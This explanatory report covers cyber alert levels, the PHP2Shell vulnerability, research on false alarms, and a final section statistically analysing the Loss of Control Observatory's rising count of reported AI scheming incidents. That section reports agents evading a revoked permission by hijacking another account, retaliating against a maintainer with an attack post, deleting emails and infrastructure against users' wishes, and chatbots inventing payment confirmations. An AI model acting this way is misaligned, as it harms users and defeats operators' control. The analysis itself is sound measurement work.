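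For example, a flaw in web servers that lets an attacker seize full control has a criticality of 4 and a lethality of 5. If most servers lack the update and have weak firewalls, both countermeasures score 2, so severity is (4 + 5) − (2 + 2) = 5, or orange. Once administrators install the update, system countermeasures rise to 5 and severity falls to 2, or yellow. A level set this way falls when defences improve, even if attackers are just as active.

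The formula began as a way to judge attacks on a particular network. In *Intrusion Risk Assessment*, a post to a security mailing list, Nicole (2003) quotes a member who called a nearly identical sum popular and treated its result as the attack's "success rate". The result is not a probability, and very different dangers can produce the same total. An undefended home computer facing a lethal attack scores (1 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 4. A moderately defended core router facing the same attack scores (5 + 5) − (3 + 3) = 4, although losing the router would do far more damage. A national body using the formula also has to guess how well thousands of different networks are defended.

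The colours also had verbal definitions, which did not always match the formula. The New Hampshire Department of Information Technology's *Cyber Security Alert Level* describes a level based on "observed events or actual damage", with yellow for moderate damage and orange for major damage. An alert raised only after damage occurs comes too late for the first victims. WaTech's *Cybersecurity threat level*, a page from Washington state's technology agency, assigns only blue to a critical flaw that attackers are exploiting without significant impact, and the advice at blue was to install updates "in the next regular cycle". The web-server flaw in the example above could therefore be orange by the formula but blue by the definition.

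The current definitions, in the Center for Internet Security's *Alert Level Information*, tie each colour to a posture.

| Colour | Threat to state and local governments | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | No known active campaigns | Routine monitoring and updates |
| **Blue** | Credible signs of opportunistic targeting | Closer monitoring, and a check that critical systems have their updates |
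| **Yellow** | Capable attackers are targeting specific governments | Active search for intruders, with leaders informed |
| **Orange** | Widespread impact from sophisticated attackers | Full incident response, with affected systems isolated |
| **Red** | A coordinated, large-scale attack | Critical functions only, with other systems offline or at a minimum |

These are more useful than the old definitions because a security manager can look up what to do. But green applies only when there is no known campaign against any of these governments, which is unlikely ever to be true again. The lowest Homeland Security colours went unused for a similar reason.

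In late November 2026 the level was yellow. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Threats* based this on events in the third quarter. The center had published 43 advisories, 12 of them about flaws that attackers were already exploiting. More reported incidents had led to finished intelligence reports, and Iran had targeted internet-connected control devices in American water and wastewater systems.

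The Iranian activity fits the definition of yellow well. The advisory counts are weaker grounds for that level, because the definitions do not specify how many advisories separate blue from yellow. Nobody outside the center can tell whether five exploited flaws would have lowered the level or 20 would have raised it. The explanation was also nearly two months old and did not cover the events of October. Its advice to install updates and be careful with email attachments is sensible at any level, while the posture for yellow calls for hunting intruders.

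### Scores for single incidents

MS-ISAC's level describes the general threat. Governments also have scales for single incidents, often in similar colours, and the two kinds of scale are easy to confuse. A country can face a high general threat without a serious incident, or a serious incident when the general threat is low.

| Scale | What officials rate | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| **US Cyber Incident Severity Schema** | Actual or likely harm, from level 0 to level 5 | Level 3 or above normally brings a joint federal response |
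| **US National Cyber Incident Scoring System** | A weighted score from 0 to 100 | Deciding which incidents get attention first |
| **UK incident categories** | Harm and the importance of the victim, from category 6 up to category 1 | Deciding who leads, from local police to ministers |

The US schema of 2016 gives federal agencies a common vocabulary. Level 3 means that an incident will probably have a demonstrable impact on public safety, national security, the economy or a few other listed interests. The scoring system helps analysts apply the schema consistently by taking a weighted average of their ratings for factors such as the effect on services, the attacker's observed activity, the type of actor, the difficulty of recovery and the potential impact. Because potential impact counts, an intrusion that reaches a power station's controls can score highly even if it damages nothing.

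US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets organisations change the categories and weights to suit their needs. It notes that the government's configuration differs from the demo's, so outsiders can check the method but not the official score.

The British categories depend less on calculation. Category 1, a national cyber emergency, involves sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths. Ministers lead the response across government. Category 6 covers attacks on individuals and early signs of attacks on small businesses. These cases go to local police.

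These scales determine who should respond and how urgently, which a general threat level cannot do. But they apply only once there is an incident to rate, so they are of little help when a dangerous flaw is public and nobody yet knows of a victim.

### PHP2Shell

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP, a free programming language that a small foundation helps to maintain. In October 2026, PHP had two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer had found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

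On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. The developers made a fix their top priority and worked in secret with large web hosts so the hosts could protect their servers before criminals learned of the problem. The developers planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on 20 October. The developers published the fixes on 21 October.

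American security agencies urged everyone to update at once. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. WordPress.com, a large host, told customers the same day that its sites were already safe (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*).

The evidence that day was mixed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that reports on the evening of 21 October did not confirm any break-ins. Two days later the security firm Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement on 25 October.

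According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had seen 35 attacks succeed against honeypots, decoy servers left open to attack. His configuration had made the attack easier. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, let alone mass exploitation, though victims may not have noticed or disclosed one.

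### Was it a false alarm?

On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Karimi's decoys confirmed, for at least one configuration, the warning that a skilled attacker could take over servers that lacked the update. The prediction that mass break-ins would follow within days was wrong.

The preparedness paradox might explain why the expected wave of break-ins did not come, since large hosts had installed the fixes early. The journalist Whittaker (2026), who admits he expected such a wave, gives some credit to this secret preparation in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. But he also thinks the world was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria likewise found that the publicly available attack programs did not seem to work.

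As with the Y2K bug, the best test is what happened to those who had done less. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers still lacked the update. They had apparently not suffered mass break-ins, so the difficulty of the attack probably mattered more than the updates in the first ten days. The test is imperfect because the early updates removed many valuable targets, which gave criminals less reason to develop a reliable attack.

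Given what people knew on 21 October, the advice to update immediately was right. Suppose an emergency update cost an organisation $500 more than a routine one and would avoid a $50,000 loss from a break-in. Updating at once was then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in before the next routine update exceeded 1 percent. These figures are invented, but a working attack existed and attempts were under way, so few administrators could have ruled out a 1 percent chance. Waiting for confirmed victims was also unsafe, because an automated attack can reach many servers within hours. Limiting access to a major site cost more and made sense only for the short time it took to install and check the fix.

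Confident predictions of disaster were harder to justify. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs distinguished between many attempted attacks, an attack that works on one server, and one that works across many configurations. On 21 October there was good evidence only for the first two. People issuing warnings could have said so and still told everyone to update.

PHP2Shell was also hard to declare over. On 27 October Lojo (2026), in *After Black October*, advised teams to verify their updates, investigate earlier attack attempts and check their configurations before closing their response. Each organisation can test those conditions for itself. But in November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which arose from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Four days later Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell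 Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another way for attackers to get in. A team that had reasonably closed its response in October therefore needed a new alert in November.

### What makes an alert level useful

The PHP2Shell warning was useful because administrators knew which versions to install. Changing the national alert colour would have added little. An alert level is more useful when many organisations have to change their behaviour together and have agreed in advance what each level requires. Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the federal government negotiate such measures with states and companies before any alert. In France, each level of the Vigipirate plan already required specific measures, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags.

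Outsiders should be able to observe whether the criteria are met. A criterion such as "credible threat" leaves the decision to whoever judges credibility. "Confirmed break-ins at three state governments within 14 days" would be cruder, but the public could check whether officials had followed the rule. Secret intelligence makes this harder for terrorism than for cyber attacks. Officials could still publish the type of evidence that each level requires, as the American plan of January 2001 did.

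Levels that call for the same action should be merged, and each alert should name the people who need to act. A nationwide orange alert imposed costs on rural towns with no obvious target. Warning only the banks concerned would have spared the towns those costs.

The rule for ending an alert should suit the danger. An alert about a plot timed for an anniversary should have an expiry date, while one about a software flaw should end when a condition is met, such as a verified update. Permanent threats allow neither, so normal security should cover them instead of an alert. The cost-loss rule can also apply to each day of an alert. An orange alert cost about $10 million a day in 2003. If it could avoid a loss of $500 million, it was worth keeping only while the chance of an attack that day was above 2 percent, and few intelligence reports can support an estimate that high for long.

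## What repeated false alarms do to the people warned

Officials often cite warning fatigue as a reason to raise an alert threshold, but the term covers three problems with different causes. Disbelief happens when people stop trusting warnings because earlier ones were false, as Aesop's villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Overload happens when people receive more alerts than they can deal with, even if every alert is correct. Habituation happens when people stop noticing a warning because it never changes, as with the orange alert for American aviation that lasted more than four years.

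A higher threshold may reduce disbelief and overload, though with more missed alarms. It does little to prevent habituation, because people learn nothing new from an alert level that has stayed the same for years, however much evidence it took to raise it.

### Tornado warnings and deaths

Tornadoes offer the best test of whether false alarms make people disbelieve warnings, because American records cover the warnings, the tornadoes and the casualties. The National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when a tornado seems imminent or is already on the ground, and advises people to shelter at once. If no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, the service counts a false alarm. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. This share, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people fare worse where it is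 high.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

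These effects are large, but the evidence is indirect. Simmons and Sutter had data on deaths but not on how many people ignored a warning. They allowed for tornado strength and warning time, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. For example, storms that are hard to forecast may also be hard for residents to see coming.

### What people say they did

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, compared answers from 804 household telephone interviews with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. They conducted the interviews between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of one of 17 severe weather events, most of them tornadoes.

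People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The team estimated that when a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and their odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. The odds of acting were less than half as high for households without an emergency plan as for those with one.

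The respondents hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. When asked to rate how common false alarms were from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50 percent in most of the areas. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count, or some other difference between the counties explains the result. Only 11 percent of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the finding.

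Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no link between the share of tornado warnings in a county that were false and whether residents said they had acted on a past warning. They surveyed about 4,160 people online in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents thought 39 percent of the tornado warnings in their area were false, while the true figure for their counties was about 87 percent. The true figure did not predict their guesses. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, possibly because people who take shelter every time have more false alarms to remember.

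In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) looked at trust instead. They surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions (Ripberger and colleagues, 2013, a conference abstract of the same title). People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical case. People's opinions of the warnings partly reflected the false alarms and missed tornadoes in their own area. Missed tornadoes also lowered trust, so a weather service that raises its warning threshold to regain trust may lose some of it by missing more tornadoes.

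### Why the tornado studies disagree

The researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor's team asked about actions in the past few weeks, Lim's team asked people to recall a past tornado, and Ripberger's team asked what people would do. Stated intentions are the weakest measure, because people can say they would take shelter and then not do it.

The county ratios are also noisy. The average respondent in Lim's surveys lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years. If every county had the same underlying ratio of 87 percent, chance alone would give the recorded ratios a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 15 points, so much of the variation was chance, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Trainor's ratios covered only three years and were probably noisier, so either the true effect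 is larger than that team estimated or the team was lucky to find one.

The official ratio does not match people's experience either. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm, though someone who watched the tornado pass may be grateful for the warning. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the official measure misstates the number of actual false alarms. When Trainor's team asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and 7 percent described a siren test or a malfunction. A ratio that combines these is a poor guide to how much trust a service has lost.

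False alarms probably do make people less likely to act on tornado warnings, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. People also fail to act for other reasons. In Lim's surveys, 459 people said they had not acted because they doubted the alert was accurate, while 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat. Although three quarters of the alarms were false, these studies didn't find anything like the complete loss of trust in Aesop's fable.

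### Experiments with advice and probabilities

In a laboratory, researchers can set the false-alarm ratio and see how people respond. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked students to manage a town's roads over 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent.

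A computer advised each student whether to salt. LeClerc set its threshold at 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent for different groups, and also showed half the students in each group the probability of frost. The table gives results for the 354 students he analysed. The costs are expected values, so they reflect the quality of the students' decisions rather than their luck.

| Threshold for advice to salt | Share of alarms that were false | Frosts without an alarm (of 18) | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
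|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 percent** | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| **20 percent** | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| **30 percent** | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| **40 percent** | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received no advice also averaged $1,084. The advice with the lowest threshold was therefore worthless on its own, although a student who followed it every night would have averaged only $963. Trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent, the remedy that follows from Roulston and Smith's model, did not significantly improve trust, compliance or decisions.

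Showing students the probability helped more. At the 20 percent threshold, it saved them $59 a night, nearly half the gap between what they spent when given only advice and the $920 they would have spent by following it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, conclude that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but that slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference.

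*Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found a larger benefit from showing people probabilities in a similar game of 100 rounds. In the version closest to a real warning, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The chance of the loss averaged 50 percent, so it was usually better not to pay, but paying was better in rounds where the chance was above 75 percent. In those rounds, students who received only advice to pay followed it 62 percent of the time, while those who saw only the probability paid 88 percent of the time and those who saw both paid 82 percent of the time.

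False alarms made students less willing to pay in later rounds, especially students who had seen only advice. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty that bare advice conveys, which makes people lose more faith in it when it turns out wrong. Advice not to pay didn't have this problem, and students followed it 86 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those who saw only the probability.

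Both experiments used students, small sums and accurate probabilities, which real forecasters may not have. In an earlier version of LeClerc's road game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 17 percent. When the chance was only slightly higher than that, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw an ordinary temperature forecast. Warnings of rare disasters also involve chances that are high enough to justify acting but sound too low to act on.

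### More alerts than analysts can read

A security operations centre is a team, often of two to ten people, that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Its software produces alerts, and analysts decide which ones need a response. Unlike a household under a tornado warning, analysts may get a new alert before they have finished dealing with the last one.

Yang (2024) reports that monitoring software at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has thousands of servers at the University of Illinois, produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or roughly 79,000 a day. The centre recorded 227 successful attacks in the 20 years to 2022, about 11 a year. These figures don't give a false-alarm ratio, since one attack can set off many alerts and analysts don't read every alert separately. But they show why Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks,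 Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, describe excessive alerts as a key challenge for security teams.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently gave false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The "99%" in the title is not a measured rate. When the researchers asked analysts what they meant by a false positive, most of the examples were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly detect something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company keeps to run old software.

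Better detection rules are needed when a detector reports an attack that didn't happen, but a detector that correctly reports an outdated version of Java needs information about the company to determine whether the alert is worth an analyst's time. Vendors who treat both as the same kind of error may make their tools less sensitive to real attacks without removing the alerts that waste analysts' time.

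The confusion may also explain a disagreement among researchers. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed staff at security operations centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019) and found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false will report few false positives, even if they spend much of the day closing alerts that need no action.

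In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six cases from its records and asked whether each was a real security problem, and why. The analysts' verdicts were right 83 percent of the time, but only 39 percent of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who could explain a case correctly.

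The test had only six cases, so it did not measure the effects of overload. Analysts with hundreds of alerts waiting would probably do worse. The weak explanations matter most when an analyst has to pass an alert to someone else, who cannot easily tell a well-founded warning from a lucky guess.

### The Target breach

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software that stole customers' card details. Months earlier, Target had bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security firm FireEye. The system detected the malicious software and raised an alarm. Target's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

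The alert came in time to help, so this was not a missed alarm in the technical sense, and a lower detection threshold would have changed nothing. FireEye's system could also have deleted the malicious files automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that security teams commonly do this because frequent false positives make them unwilling to let a tool act by itself and risk disrupting the business.

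It is less clear why the team in Minneapolis ignored the alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the new system (disbelief) or had too many other alerts (overload). More accurate alerts would have addressed the scepticism, but an overloaded team would have needed more staff or fewer alerts.

### The load in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. These are ordinary crimes rather than rogue AI activity. Whitehouse (2026), the centre's chief technology officer, wrote in the weekly newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary* on 14 November that such attacks were fast and widespread but not sophisticated, and called them "the new normal". Two weeks later Whitehouse quoted the NCSC's assessment that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The attacks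 had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper to carry out.

He also warned that the volume, intensity and duration of the attacks could overwhelm organisations. Duration matters because a backlog outlasts the surge that caused it. For example, if a team can review 200 alerts a day and normally receives 180, a surge to 300 a day for ten days leaves it with 1,000 unread alerts. When the rate returns to normal, the team can clear only 20 of these a day, so it needs 50 days to catch up. An intruder whose alert is in the backlog may have weeks to work undisturbed.

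Many of the extra alerts in such a surge would be correct, because an attempted break-in is a real attack even if it fails. A tool with no false alarms could therefore still overload its users. Whitehouse advised finding out which systems are exposed to the internet, keeping their number small and making them resilient. This reduces alerts without making detection less sensitive.

### Warnings that never change

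There is less direct evidence on habituation. Lim's team found that people in counties with more tornado warnings were no less likely to say they had acted, so repetition alone doesn't seem to make people ignore a warning. But a tornado warning soon ends and the next one is news, so the finding may not apply to an alert level that stays in place for years.

The Homeland Security colour-coded alerts are an imperfect test, because people may have ignored them for other reasons. Few Americans had changed their routine because of the alerts even in 2003, when the system was about a year old and people had had little time to get used to it.

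### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The National Weather Service has tried to reduce its false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73 to 70 percent between 2011 and 2015, but the share of tornadoes with a warning also fell, from 75 to 58 percent, and the average notice fell from 15 minutes to eight. For every 100 tornadoes, false alarms therefore fell from about 203 to 135, while tornadoes without a warning rose from 25 to 42. The service avoided about four false alarms for each additional tornado it missed.

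That looks like a poor trade, because Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had effects of about equal size on casualties, so the service could not save lives by worsening one to improve the other. LeClerc's students did no better with a threshold of 30 percent than with 20, but they did worse with 10 percent, half the level that the cost-loss rule recommended. The fear that people will stop believing warnings is therefore a good reason not to set a threshold below the cost-loss level, but only a weak reason to set it higher.

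Grouping related alerts reduces overload without discarding evidence. In one of Moosmann's cases, a routine security scan inside the organisation produced 15 alerts from 2,034 logged events in four hours. An analyst who saw the alerts together, labelled as coming from the organisation's own scanner, could have dismissed them in one step. Grouping is risky because software may put a real attack in the same group as harmless activity. The logic is sound, but none of these studies compared teams that grouped their alerts with teams that did not.

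Organisations can also let software close alerts, including software built on language models. This saves analysts' time, but the software needs an alert threshold of its own, and nobody will notice its mistakes unless people check a sample of the alerts it closed. Eighteen of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi's survey thought a human had to take part in the first analysis of a possible attack. Their opinion predates current language models, so it is weak evidence about what those models can do.

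Stating probabilities has the best experimental support of these remedies. It reduces disbelief because people expect a warning of a 30 percent chance to be false most of the time. For rare disasters, a warning should also include advice on what to do, because LeClerc's results suggest that a low number alone can discourage people from acting. Warnings can also compare the risk with its usual level. LeClerc cites experimental evidence that such comparisons lead people to take precautions, but notes that they can make people too cautious.

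Explaining false alarms afterwards would take little effort and could plausibly help, but these researchers did not test it. According to Trainor and colleagues, the National Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false or why. A third of their respondents thought of false alarms as warnings given without good cause, and explaining what the forecasters saw might change some of their minds. LeClerc also cites a study in which drivers who could recognise the cause of a false alarm tolerated it better.

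Explaining the system in advance seems to achieve less. Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how they had calculated the advice, and it made little difference. LeClerc also found little difference when he told students that following the advice would leave them better off in the long run.

### From households to governments

A false alarm may discourage a government more than a household. A household that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses perhaps half an hour, and Lim's respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude after false alarms. A government that bought too much vaccine in 2009 had bills to pay and inquiries to answer. But even an expensive false alarm, such as one that makes people leave home for days, doesn't always discourage them. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would do so again.

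Governments also receive too few major alarms for a false-alarm ratio to be very informative. A county in the American southeast may have a dozen tornado warnings in five years, while WHO has declared fewer than ten PHEICs since 2009. Officials are more likely to judge WHO by one or two memorable cases than by its average record. The tornado studies compare averages across many warnings, so they provide little evidence about how a single notorious false alarm affects a health minister.

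The experiments on probabilities may carry over better to officials, who usually have days rather than minutes to decide and can ask what evidence supports a number. But officials also have to defend spending to voters, and a reluctant minister can cite a 10 percent chance as a reason to wait. A probability will help such a minister decide only if someone also states the cost of acting and the loss that acting would avoid.

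The research on overload applies most directly, because governments employ people who, like security analysts, sort through streams of reports. WHO's outbreak staff were already overloaded in 2014, when Ebola was spreading in West Africa. An overloaded agency gains little from another source of alerts unless it assigns someone to read them and gives that person the authority to act.

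## Reading the 2026 rise in reported AI loss-of-control incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, which counts reports of AI systems acting against their users' intentions, is the closest thing AI has to a disease-surveillance series. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported in August that the observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The increase could mean that AI agents had become less obedient, or that more people were using them or posting about them.

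### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the observatory's method and its results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only disobedient or only covert.

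The paper's software first collects posts from the social network X that mention AI, match a long list of search terms for misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts in five months. A cheap language model then discards clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. The paper's abstract calls the remaining 183,420 posts transcripts, but most contained no good evidence of misbehaviour.

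A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, next reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. It is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence points elsewhere. A score of 5 means the post shows clear evidence and misbehaviour is more likely than a mundane explanation, though the matter may be minor. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

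The last step removes duplicates, which matters because 112 of the 895 posts concerned a single incident. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop. The software groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. After the team reviewed every group of three or more posts, 698 incidents remained.

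Of these, 516 scored 5 and 30 scored 7 or more. The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting.

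Those two cases fit the definition of rogue AI activity, but the count also includes chatbots that invented payment confirmations and an agent that a stranger talked into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues also concede that the most harmful incidents may have been misunderstandings. One coding agent deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work, but it may simply not have foreseen the result.

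### How accurate is the count?

A small error rate matters because so few posts qualify. Opus 4.6 gave about one screened post in 200 a score of 5 or more. If it wrongly passed one screened post in 400, about half of the 895 that qualified would be errors. The team tested it on 52 posts, where it agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate of one in 400.

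In the first month, the system found 65 incidents among 31,159 screened posts, or 0.21 percent. Even if all 65 were errors, the same error rate would produce only about 110 of the 319 incidents in the final month. False positives therefore can't explain the rise unless the scoring became less accurate over time.

Some duplicates also remained. Five posts about the coding service Replit were counted as five incidents, although by the team's own description two of them concern the same deleted database and two the same erased codebase. The database appears to be one whose deletion *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the data begin. The observatory dates incidents by when people post about them, so an old incident can be counted as new. Conversely, as incidents become more common, the software is more likely to merge separate ones that involve the same product and action, which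 would make a real rise look smaller.

### Was July a record?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last 32 days of their data as in the first 32. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold.

The latest available monthly counts are for June and July 2026. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an online digest from Daily News, reports 306 incidents in July, up 93.67 percent, which implies 158 in June. It also reports a total of 1,664 by August. If that total starts in October 2025, subtraction leaves about 500 incidents for the spring.

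| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 October to 12 November 2025** | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| **13 November to 8 February 2026** | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| **9 February to 12 March** | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| **13 March to 31 May** | 80 | about 500 | about 6 |
| **June** | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| **July** | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |

The daily rate in July's "record" month was therefore no higher than in February and March. The most likely explanation for the "record" is that the observatory now compares calendar months. At 10 incidents a day, February's 28 days would have had only about 280. March would have reached about 310 only if the high rate had lasted all month, and the spring figure suggests it didn't.

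A change of method could also have affected the comparison. The definition seems to be the same, since Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) still describes the incidents as AI systems behaving against users' intentions, but it is less clear whether the search terms or the scoring model have changed. The spring figure is also uncertain, because The News International describes the total of more than 1,600 as covering 2026 alone. If that is right, the spring rate was nearer 9 a day and June was even more unusual.

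Either way, the earlier trend did not continue. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues estimated that incidents were growing by about 47 percent a month. At that rate, the late February level would have grown to roughly 1,900 incidents in July, about six times as many as the observatory found.

### A test for an abnormal rise

An epidemiologist who saw cases jump from 158 to 306 would first ask whether chance could explain it. The simplest assumption is that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate. Monthly counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 158, the standard deviation is √158, or 12.6, and July is

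(306 − 158) / 12.6 = 11.8

standard deviations above June. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

Incidents are not independent, though. A faulty update can cause many at once, and one widely shared post encourages other users to post their own. This makes the variance larger than the mean, which statisticians call overdispersion. If the variance is ten times the mean, the standard deviation is √1,580, or 39.7, and July is only 3.7 standard deviations above June.

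Both calculations treat 158 as the true normal level, but it is a single noisy count. The variance of the difference between two independent Poisson counts is the sum of their means, so a fairer standard deviation is √(158 + 306), or 21.5. July is then 6.9 standard deviations above June, or 2.2 if the variance is ten times the mean. A gap of 2.2 standard deviations is some evidence of a real rise, but a body that watches many such series would see gaps of that size fairly often by chance.

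The team measured a variance of 1.8 times the mean in its daily counts, after allowing for a steady trend. July still stands out clearly with that much overdispersion. But daily counts can understate the overdispersion, because a wave of attention that lasts for weeks raises many days together and so adds little variation from one day to the next.

The earlier 2026 figures give a rough idea of how much incident counts vary over longer periods. Scaled to 31 days, the three periods before July had about 309, 195 and 163 incidents. Their mean is 222 and their standard deviation is 77, so July was about one standard deviation above the recent average, and its rise looks dramatic mainly because June was quiet. Three periods of unequal length are a poor baseline, but they imply a variance far more than ten times the mean.

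The rise between autumn and late winter is more robust. The increase from 65 to 319 is 13 standard deviations under the Poisson model, and still about 4 if the variance is ten times the mean. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found a significant upward trend after controlling for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI. The trend remained significant when they allowed for overdispersion, though the p-value rose from less than one in a billion to 0.006.

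### More agents, more posts or worse behaviour

Statistical significance shows only that something changed. The number of reported incidents, N, is roughly

N = H × r × s,

where H is the number of hours that agents spend working, r is the number of incidents per agent-hour, and s is the share of incidents that someone notices, posts on X and describes well enough to pass the scoring. Only a rise in r means that agents are behaving worse. Suppose that agents worked 25 percent more hours in July than in June and that users became 55 percent more likely to post about an incident. Reports would rise by a factor of 1.25 × 1.55, or 1.94, which is the increase the observatory found, with no change in r at all.

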